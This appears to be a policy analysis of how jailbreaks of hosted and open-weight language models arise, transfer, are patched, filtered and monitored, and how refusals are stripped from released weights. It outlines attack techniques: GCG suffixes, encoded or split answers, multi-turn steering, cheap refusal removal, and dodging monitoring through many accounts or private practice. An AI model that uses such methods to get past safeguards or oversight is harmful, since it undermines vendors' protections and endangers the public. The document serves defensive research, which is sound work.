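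In the formula from the previous section, this kind of transfer mainly raises s, the chance that a blocked attacker moves to an open-weight model. It has little effect on r, which depends on how capable that model is. Transfer matters most for ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks. Attackers who can remove a model's refusals don't need a jailbreak for it, so a low transfer rate would not hold them back.

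Transfer from open-weight models to hosted ones also helps attackers prepare. They can try thousands of prompts on their own machine, where no vendor can log the failures or ban the account, and use methods such as GCG that require the weights. The vendor sees only the finished attempt. The distillation result makes this more worrying, because an attacker could, in principle, ask a hosted model harmless questions, train a private model on the answers and develop jailbreaks on that model. Monitoring for harmful requests would find nothing suspicious until the attacker tried the jailbreaks on the hosted model. However, the distillation study did not test this on a hosted model, and companies can look for other signs of large-scale copying.

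Jailbreaks developed on open-weight models usually transfer poorly to hosted ones, as the competition results and the recent GCG tests show. An attacker can still prepare many candidates in private and needs only one to work, but each candidate that fails on the hosted model gives the vendor a chance to notice. Public weights therefore make hosted defences more valuable against these attacks, because the hosted service is the only place where anyone can detect or stop an attack developed in private.

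A company that sells a hosted model may make it easier to jailbreak by publishing the weights of a closely related model. GCG suffixes made on a small Qwen model kept a quarter to a third of their success within the Qwen family and almost none outside it, which suggests that jailbreaks developed on a related model are more likely to transfer. It is unclear how much this matters for any real pair of products. The organisers of the 2026 competition considered a similar risk when deciding what to publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not transferred to any closed model, and shared the full dataset only with the two government institutes.

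### Using transfer to screen prompts

Defenders can also exploit how easily jailbreaks transfer from strong models to weak ones. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose testing each prompt on a very small model before the main model receives it. A jailbreak will sometimes make the small model produce something harmful, which a classifier can recognise.

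Two existing kinds of filter trade speed against the number of jailbreaks they catch. A classifier that reads only the prompt is fast but misses many jailbreaks, because the harmful intent may not be visible until a model answers. A classifier that also reads the answer catches more, but the main model has to write the whole answer first.

Cai and colleagues first checked whether jailbreaks for large models work on small ones. They generated about 30,000 prompts against three models, the largest with around 70 billion parameters, and ran them on six models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. The jailbreaks transferred inconsistently, but a filter can still work if the small model behaves differently on jailbreaks than on ordinary requests. Ordinary requests almost never led to an unsafe answer, while jailbreak prompts often led to at least a few unsafe answers in 20 tries.

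In the main test, the small "draft" model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and a classifier checks them all. If it flags four or more (over 15%), the system refuses the request. Otherwise the prompt goes to the main model. Users never see the drafts, so it does not matter that they are badly written.

The better version of the system let through 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same classifier given only the prompt, and 17.4% fewer than the classifier given the main model's answer. The second difference varied so much between cases that the system must sometimes have done worse. Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only classifier. Waiting for the main model's full answer took more than 100 seconds in some tests, but those ran on a single processor, and a commercial service would answer much faster. All three approaches handled about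 98% of harmless prompts correctly, but wrongly refusing even 2% would be a serious nuisance on a service with millions of users.

The average hides a large difference between attacks. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which produces more natural-sounding prompts. GCG suffixes are easier to counter, and they already work poorly against current hosted models. Cipher jailbreaks would probably be difficult to counter too, since a model with 125 million parameters is unlikely to decode the request and therefore unlikely to produce anything harmful.

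Attackers may also adapt. Cai and colleagues argue that it is hard to write a prompt that fools the main model but not the draft model, because the two split text into different units. But the draft models they tested are open-weight, so an attacker who learned which one a vendor used could download it, reproduce the filter and send the hosted service only the prompts that passed. A vendor could respond by keeping its draft model private or changing it often.

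## What patches, filters and monitoring achieve on hosted models

Vendors respond to new jailbreaks in roughly the same way. Someone reports the jailbreak, or the company notices it in its logs, and staff reproduce it. They then change the model or its filters, test the change, release it and look for variants that still work. A jailbreak can survive if any of these steps fails.

### From a report to a fix

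OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this kind of patching in unusual detail. From May 2025, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They met OpenAI staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed how the product was built, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. These were partly ordinary software flaws, which are usually quicker to fix than a weakness in how a model learned to refuse.

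Criminals have no reason to report a jailbreak that works, so the vendor has to find those cases itself. It can use slower checks or human reviewers after it sends an answer, so it may recognise a harmful one that it could not identify in time to stop. But a jailbreak that disguises the answer may get past these checks too.

Jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce. Some prompts work only some of the time, so a single failed test does not show that a report was wrong. The cause may also be unexpected. In one of Anthropic's bounty programmes, a software error made it appear that a tester had found a universal jailbreak of the company's new filters. The filters had flagged the answers correctly, but the error let up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) reach the user after each flag.

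A fix can be narrow or broad. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both. When government testers found that certain false annotations could fool an early classifier, the company patched that weakness directly. When they found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A redesign presumably takes longer, but it can stop jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.

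Before release, the vendor needs to check that the new jailbreak fails, that old ones still fail and that harmless requests still get through. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't include the effect of the filters around the model.

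A good fix can still fail if the company sets up the product badly. The UK testers found configuration flaws that let harmful material enter or leave OpenAI's products without triggering moderation. Companies also choose which products get their strongest safeguards, so a patch to one may leave another exposed.

Developers and government testers now automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and planned to continue throughout deployment. Government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into an effective universal one. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

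### Training a filter on one example

If a vendor trains its filter on a single new jailbreak, the filter may learn to block only that one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a remedy called jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarises how it works and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each type of jailbreak. The vendor then uses these prompts, together with harmless ones, to update its defences.

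The experiment tested six types of jailbreak on three models (GPT-4o and two small open-weight models), each behind a filter that reads incoming prompts. Of the five defenses tested, training the filter further worked best. After one example of each type, it cut the success rate of new attempts by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the filter had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

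The second figure better reflects real attacks, because attackers change a jailbreak when it stops working. But it probably overstates the method's effectiveness. Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, for instance by adding another layer of encoding, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past the updated filter. They also assume that the vendor will detect successful jailbreaks afterwards, and a fast update is of little use if detection takes weeks.

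The best method barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but this test also favoured it. The researchers measured refusals on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and used harmless prompts from the same collection to train the filter. Part of the filter's apparent precision may therefore be specific to that collection.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of filters under sustained attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The company can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating more examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway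 through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a protected prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attempt answered six questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's.

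The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of its training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. People sometimes quote these modest increases alongside the thousands of hours of human testing, but that testing was done on the prototype.

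Later testers did break filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses. Attackers could split harmful material into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the question. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They then built a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small classifier checks everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one.

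Testers attacked all three systems using eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | About 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
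| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | About 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | About 114,000 | None |

The exchange classifier looks about twice as robust as the earlier design, but two jailbreaks are too few to establish that. A standard 95% interval around two events runs from about 1 to 32 per million attempts, which includes the earlier design's rate of 19 per million. The two-stage result also suggests an improvement, though the questions and payments had changed by then. The zero in the last column may overstate the two-stage system's robustness, because the paper seems to apply a stricter standard there, requiring detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

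The final system adds a probe, a detector that needs very little compute and reads the main model's internal activity while the model writes. It uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and flags 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers. This is strong evidence that the filter would stop most amateurs, but weaker evidence that it would stop a well-resourced group with its own automated tools, given what experts did to the previous version.

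Filters can also reduce the harm from jailbreaks they fail to stop. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had got past the earlier filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, while guessing would give about 25%. The formula in the opening section assumes that attackers who get past a patch get the unpatched model's full help, so it understates the filter's effect in cases like these. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone may find another that reduces accuracy less.

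### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute uses a simpler measure, the time its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. For the earlier model, testers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, which succeeded on 98% of biological-misuse requests. For the later one, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new attack, which succeeded on 89%.

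The same source shows how uneven the improvement has been.

| Comparison | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Same model, different requests | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
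| Open-weight model and well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It attributes gains in robustness mainly to the money and effort companies put into defences, since more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says his team has built more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have improved.

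Much of the 40-fold rise comes from the difference between using a published attack and inventing a new one. As long as a published jailbreak works, anyone can reuse an expert's work within minutes. Once the vendor blocks it, the next attacker has to put in similar effort to find another or wait for someone else to publish one. This matters a great deal for ordinary users, but less for a professional team, for whom seven hours is less than a day's work.

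These times come from specialists, and the institute expects novices to take far longer. But the institute measured whether the model complied, which may be a poor indicator of risk if the information is wrong or a novice could not use it. Two models are also a small sample for inferring a trend.

Results from 2026 are mixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a May New York Times article, says the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is much longer than the 10 minutes the institute reported for non-biological misuse in 2025, so stronger defences may have spread to cybersecurity, though the tests involved different models and requests. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that the UK institute, the US government and others had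 tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

### Known jailbreaks and long conversations

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many jailbreaks from a private catalogue worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The figures come from 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks from researchers through a bounty programme and sells security products based on such findings, so it has a commercial interest in showing that new models still need testing.

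The last count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. The trend is also hard to convert into a block rate without knowing how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains. If Anthropic had already seen some of them, through 0DIN or elsewhere, the falling count partly measures how well it patches known jailbreaks rather than how well its models resist new ones.

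Tests by the technology company Cisco in July 2026 had much less favourable results. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns by gradually steering each conversation around the model's restrictions. Success rates reached 88%. Attackers who adapt to a model's responses generally do better than tests with fixed prompts suggest.

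These results do not directly contradict the tests of Constitutional Classifiers. The 88% is a maximum, and some information about biological weapons is much easier to get than detailed answers to every question on a list. The UK institute also found that safeguards can be uneven even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get several worrying answers from a model that would still block most of a long project. The long project is the more relevant test for a vendor estimating q, the chance that a patch holds throughout an attacker's effort.

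### What monitoring adds

A filter has to run before the user sees the answer. Monitoring can take days, which lets a vendor use slower checks, compare conversations and look at everything an account has done. Monitoring can therefore detect misuse that no filter would catch from a single exchange.

Monitoring requires the vendor to keep records. Without them, staff who learned of a jailbreak would have trouble working out who else had used it. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. It acknowledges that the rule has real drawbacks with customers. The company says its strategy is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to rely on monitoring to shut down the ones that succeed.

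Monitoring works especially well against people who are still developing a jailbreak. By the end of the UK institute's work with OpenAI in 2025, testers could not find a universal jailbreak without setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and concluded that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. Measurements of expert time may therefore understate how hard it is to attack the full service. Anthropic's bounty results may understate the difficulty too, because testers made tens of thousands of attempts for each high-risk jailbreak. Attackers can lower the risk of a ban by spreading attempts over many accounts or practising on an open-weight model, although jailbreaks developed on open-weight models usually transfer poorly to the best-defended hosted models.

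Vendors can also detect campaigns made up of requests that look harmless one at a time. In October 2026, according to The Record, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. A comment written for a fake persona looks much like any other comment, so a filter that blocked such requests would also block many honest users. Investigators can instead look for several accounts promoting the same story or following the same instructions. Much of what these campaigns do needs no jailbreak, so stopping it is a benefit of hosting a model but does not belong in an estimate of the jailbreak harm that patches prevent.

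Scientific misuse poses a similar problem. In a September threat report, Anthropic said it had stopped attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC7 Chicago, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the biological part consisted of five cases involving scientists. A scientist's question may seem reasonable on its own and raise concern only when seen with the rest of the work. It is also hard to tell how much harm Anthropic prevented, because research that could support a weapon is not necessarily meant to.

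A banned user keeps any answers they already have and may just switch to another account or model. Vendors can make monitoring more useful by also using its results to decide what to block. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, including some requests with both harmless and harmful uses. This lets the vendor apply stricter safeguards to those users without imposing them on everyone.

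Threat reports are a biased sample of AI misuse because no company has logs for models that people run on their own computers. Misuse of an open-weight model usually comes to light only if investigators seize a machine, a victim finds traces of the model or the user talks about it.

An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse, half on hosted models and half on open-weight ones. If vendors detect and publish 20% of the hosted cases, and outsiders discover 1% of the open-weight cases, the public record will contain 100 hosted cases and 5 open-weight ones. Hosted models would appear to account for 95% of misuse instead of 50%. Using this record to estimate h, the hosted share of jailbreak-enabled harm, would nearly double the apparent benefit of a patch. The bias also affects comparisons between companies, because a vendor that investigates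 thoroughly will report more misuse than one that investigates little.

### One report, several vendors

A jailbreak discovered on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. This makes a patch by one company less effective, but it also makes reporting the jailbreak more valuable, because every company that hears about it can block it.

The benefit of patching can grow faster than the number of vendors that patch. Suppose three vendors each account for 20% of jailbreak-enabled harm, and the same jailbreak works on all their models. If only one blocks it (q = 0.99), most of the people it stops can move to the other two. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.9, now counting moves to other hosted models as well, the patch removes about 5.5% of all jailbreak-enabled harm. If all three vendors block it, attackers can move only to open-weight models. If these are a poor substitute, with s =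 0.5 and r = 0.2, the three patches remove about 53% of the harm, nearly ten times as much as one patch. If open-weight models are as good a substitute as the other hosted models, the three patches remove only about 17%, or three times as much as one.

The best-documented route for such reports is through governments. The UK institute and CAISI both test models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. The UK institute's work with the two companies on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Because the same team tests several companies' systems, it can try a method that worked on one against the others. However, the companies' accounts mainly cover reports on their own systems and don't make clear how far the institutes pass findings from one company to another.

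Testers have good reasons to be cautious about passing findings on. OpenAI gave the UK testers access to the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores and details of its safeguard design. A jailbreak report based on such information could reveal commercial secrets or help someone attack the company that supplied it. The report may also be less useful to other companies. Anthropic describes some of the jailbreaks that government testers found as tailored to its own defences, and these may not work against a competitor's filters. A jailbreak that exploits a weakness common to many models is more worth sharing.

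Vendors can also find jailbreaks through bounty programmes. Anthropic values public programmes for the number and variety of reports they attract, and uses specialist teams to find subtler problems. A firm such as 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks for many models, can test each new release against its whole catalogue on the first day. Vendors benefit if they receive the details promptly. Publishing a jailbreak openly informs all vendors at once, but it also informs attackers, and some of the models they might use will never be patched.

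### Requests blocked by mistake

A filter could block every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a block rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. The practical version of Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one request in 260. The 2026 system flagged about one in 2,000. On a service handling 100 million requests a day, those rates would produce about 380,000 and 50,000 refusals a day, respectively.

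Most of the remaining refusals could still be mistakes, because dangerous requests are probably very rare. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter catches it, a flag rate of 0.05% means that the filter flags 50 requests in 100,000 and 49 of them are harmless. A vendor that banned people after a single flag would ban mostly innocent users, which is one reason to look at repeated behaviour before acting against an account.

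The average also doesn't show which users are affected most. Someone asking for a recipe will almost never trigger a filter for biological weapons, while a virologist might trigger it every day. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. According to Anthropic, many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. The people affected are often those who defend against the dangers the filters target, and delaying their work can also cause harm.

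Strong filters also block some legitimate work, which limits how far vendors can extend them. The UK institute suggests that misuse with few legitimate counterparts may be easier to block without losing useful work. Cybersecurity is difficult because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Vendors can ease the problem by checking who the user is. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity functions of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders, so it can filter the public version more strictly. Preventing misuse then depends partly on the identity check, because an attacker who obtains a trusted account faces weaker safeguards than an ordinary user.

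## Why released weights cannot be patched

A developer that finds a flaw after publishing a model's weights can only publish corrected ones. The old copies keep working, and nobody has to replace them.

The developer is also less likely than the vendor of a hosted model to hear of the flaw. It receives no logs from private copies, so it depends on researchers, customers and journalists to report problems. If it trains a corrected version, companies that build products on the model have good reasons to switch, but this can be slow because many of them use a version that someone else has adapted, and that person has to repeat the adaptation on the new weights. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, often in different jurisdictions.

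The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes how a developer can still slow a released model's spread by no longer offering the download, and get people to abandon the model sooner by releasing a safer replacement. Stopping the download helps only if the developer acts very quickly. At 3 million downloads a month, roughly the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model would have about 700,000 downloads in a week. Many of those would be repeat or automated downloads, but one surviving copy is enough for someone to start sharing it again. A replacement works best on users who want the most capable model available, but an attacker who needs one particular task done can keep using an old model that does it.

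Researchers are developing ways to trace private copies, such as watermarks in the weights and statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting, which helps investigators even though criminals can take steps to avoid it. The methods can help identify which model someone used, but only after an investigator has found the model or its output.

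### Removing refusals

A model usually learns most of what it knows before developers teach it to refuse requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, so someone who can edit them can suppress the refusals and keep most of the knowledge. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes research from 2024 showing that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. People who share models with suppressed refusals often call them "abliterated" or "uncensored".

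A model edited to remove its refusals answers plain requests, so its owner needs no jailbreak. Whether a jailbreak transfers matters mainly for people who only write prompts, and even they can often download a copy that someone else has edited. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that blocked attackers will stay away from open-weight models.

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reviewed the research in an August 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In one experiment, researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% with less than $200 of computing. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a much larger model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Larger models are harder to alter, according to Hadley, but researchers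 have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

Only one person has to pay this cost. If 1,000 people download a modified copy that cost $1,200 to make, that comes to $1.20 each, and they only need to know how to run the model. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Many of these are presumably variants of the same few originals. They are also weak evidence of criminal intent, since plenty of people dislike refusals for reasons unrelated to crime.

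Editing the weights can make a model less capable, which would reduce r, the harm an attacker can achieve after switching. The loss seems to be modest. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against modification. Modification could make every model much more willing to answer harmful requests without reducing its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. The loss could be larger on long tasks, where errors accumulate.

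The safeguards on a capable open-weight model can be weak from the start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, so they had an interest in the contrast. The comparison is still relevant because attackers can choose between a protected service and weights without that protection.

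### How models respond to plain requests

How much an attacker gains by removing refusals depends on how often the original model refuses. Hadley's article reports a pilot test that gives some idea of refusal rates. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four hosted. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed. Each prompt came in three versions. One stated an intention to cause harm, one mentioned no harmful purpose, and one claimed the user was a researcher.

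The testers sent each prompt once, with no jailbreak and no follow-up question. Twenty-five of the models had their normal safety training, and the other two were publicly available copies without it, included as a worst case. To decide whether an answer gave real help, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the answer.

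| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that refused outright | 57% |
| Responses that began with a refusal or warning, then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Responses that gave real help beyond an ordinary search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Refusals of requests about explosives | About 80% |
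| Compliance with requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations | About two-thirds |
| Compliance by the two copies without safety training | 89% and 100% |

Lying about one's job is barely a jailbreak, yet it raised compliance by a factor of about two and a half. Patching a hosted model does not affect an attacker who can get an answer this way from an open-weight model. However, the test counts every answer to these prompts as a failure, and a developer might defend some of the answers given to someone claiming to be a researcher.

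The two modified copies pull the overall refusal rate down slightly. Assuming every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 models refused outright about 61% of the time. Removing refusals would raise the share of requests that get some kind of answer from roughly 39% to between 89% and 100%. This is a substantial gain for someone who needs many answers, but the estimate is based on only two modified models.

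Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked as the safest models in the test. Hadley concludes that the main dividing line is not between open and closed models. This seems right for unmodified models, and it means an open-weight developer can train refusals that compare well with those of hosted models. Those refusals may deter a casual user, but not someone who edits the weights or downloads an edited copy.

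Hadley calls every figure in the test a lower bound. This is reasonable for the chance that a persistent user gets an answer, because a real user can rephrase the request or try again. It is less clear that the figures are a lower bound on harm, since nobody tested whether a person could carry out an attack with the answers. The testers used no jailbreaks, so the test cannot show how well a patch works or how often jailbreaks transfer. It is useful here mainly for measuring how much help people can get from ordinary models without a jailbreak.

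### Hosts, sharing sites and licences

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can filter requests, keep logs and ban customers much as a vendor can. These controls cover the most use for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run those models themselves. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, it takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, while a good gaming computer might have 16 to 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, needs about 160 gigabytes at the same compression, so a small company or a determined hobbyist could run it.

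Hosts' filters could therefore reach most ordinary users of the largest models, but hardly anyone for whom a small model is enough. Most of these filters are also voluntary. Hadley describes size as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody with enough hardware runs a modified frontier model as a service from a permissive country. A professional team can also rent hardware and run its own copy, and the company that owns the machines may then not see the prompts. Hadley suggests that hosts check customers who run modified models at scale. Such checks would help in some of these cases, though a customer can lie about what it is running.

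Hosts face the same substitution problem as vendors. Suppose 100 attackers turn to open-weight models, 70 through hosting companies and 30 on their own machines. If the hosts' filters stop 90% of the 70, they stop 63 people. If half of those then switch to an unfiltered host or run a model themselves, the filters have stopped about 32 of the 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strict host achieves little unless most of its competitors are strict too.

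Model-sharing sites control how easily people find modified copies. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily show that someone designed it for any of these purposes, so the policy may allow many such models. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Another modified GLM-5.3 by the same uploader was still there in November, behind a page asking users to accept conditions. According to the uploader's tests, it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

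Removing one model among thousands of similar ones probably stops almost nobody. Removing all of them would do more, since a beginner would have to look on less convenient sites or learn to edit a model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly distinguishes between determined criminals removing safeguards themselves and someone distributing the results to everyone. A thorough clean-up would be hard. Casper and colleagues say that sharing sites already struggle to identify models that break their rules, and uploaders would presumably stop using the tags that make modified models easy to find. A clean-up would also remove models that people use for legitimate work.

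Licences affect the fewest attackers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them with almost no conditions. A stricter licence could prohibit harmful uses or require hosting companies to run filters. Such terms might influence established companies, which can be sued and have reputations to protect, and through them some of their customers, but they would not deter someone already planning a crime. Enforcing them also requires proof of which model a company is running, which is one use Casper and colleagues suggest for tracing methods.

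### Making refusals harder to remove

Since these outside controls leave large gaps, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. One approach, tamper-resistant training, aims to make safeguards survive further training by users. For example, a developer can simulate an attacker's retraining while training the model, and adjust the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterward.

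Papers that propose defences against harmful retraining often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best last only several hundred training steps, each of which is a small update to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute says that users can undo current defences in minutes with dozens of examples.

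A developer can only train a model against the modifications it thinks of, and an attacker can choose another. Casper and colleagues point out that each existing method prepares a model for a narrow class of attacks. The dangerous knowledge generally remains in the weights, so an attacker only has to restore access to it, which is easier than teaching the model from scratch. Defences that resist attacks for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, and a developer that wants people to use its model will accept only limited damage.

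Testing is also unreliable. Hossain and colleagues report that researchers choose different attacks and measures, which makes their claims hard to compare. When Hossain's team searched systematically for the settings that did the most damage to each model, defences that had looked promising mostly failed. A real attacker can do the same search in private, for as long as they like.

Before publishing weights, few developers appear to test whether their safeguards can be removed. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has tried to remove its own safeguards and published the results. That may be slightly too harsh, since Casper and colleagues credit OpenAI with testing what gpt-oss could do after harmful retraining, although it was the only leading open-weight model for which they knew of such a test.

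### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained enough keywords from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged in the later stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

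The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. This was the strongest resistance to harmful retraining demonstrated in an open-weight language model at the time.

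The improvement looks much smaller when measured in dollars. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the 2025 filtering would cost less than $100. A single retraining run would take about ten hours on a modern data-centre chip and cost roughly $50. If an attack costs a few dollars, nearly any attacker could still afford it at ten times the price. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model, and for some people those would be the main obstacles.

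Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on protein language models. These models learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without data on viral proteins.

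As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and several other families showed hardly any, so the average shows little about how well filtering protects against a particular virus.

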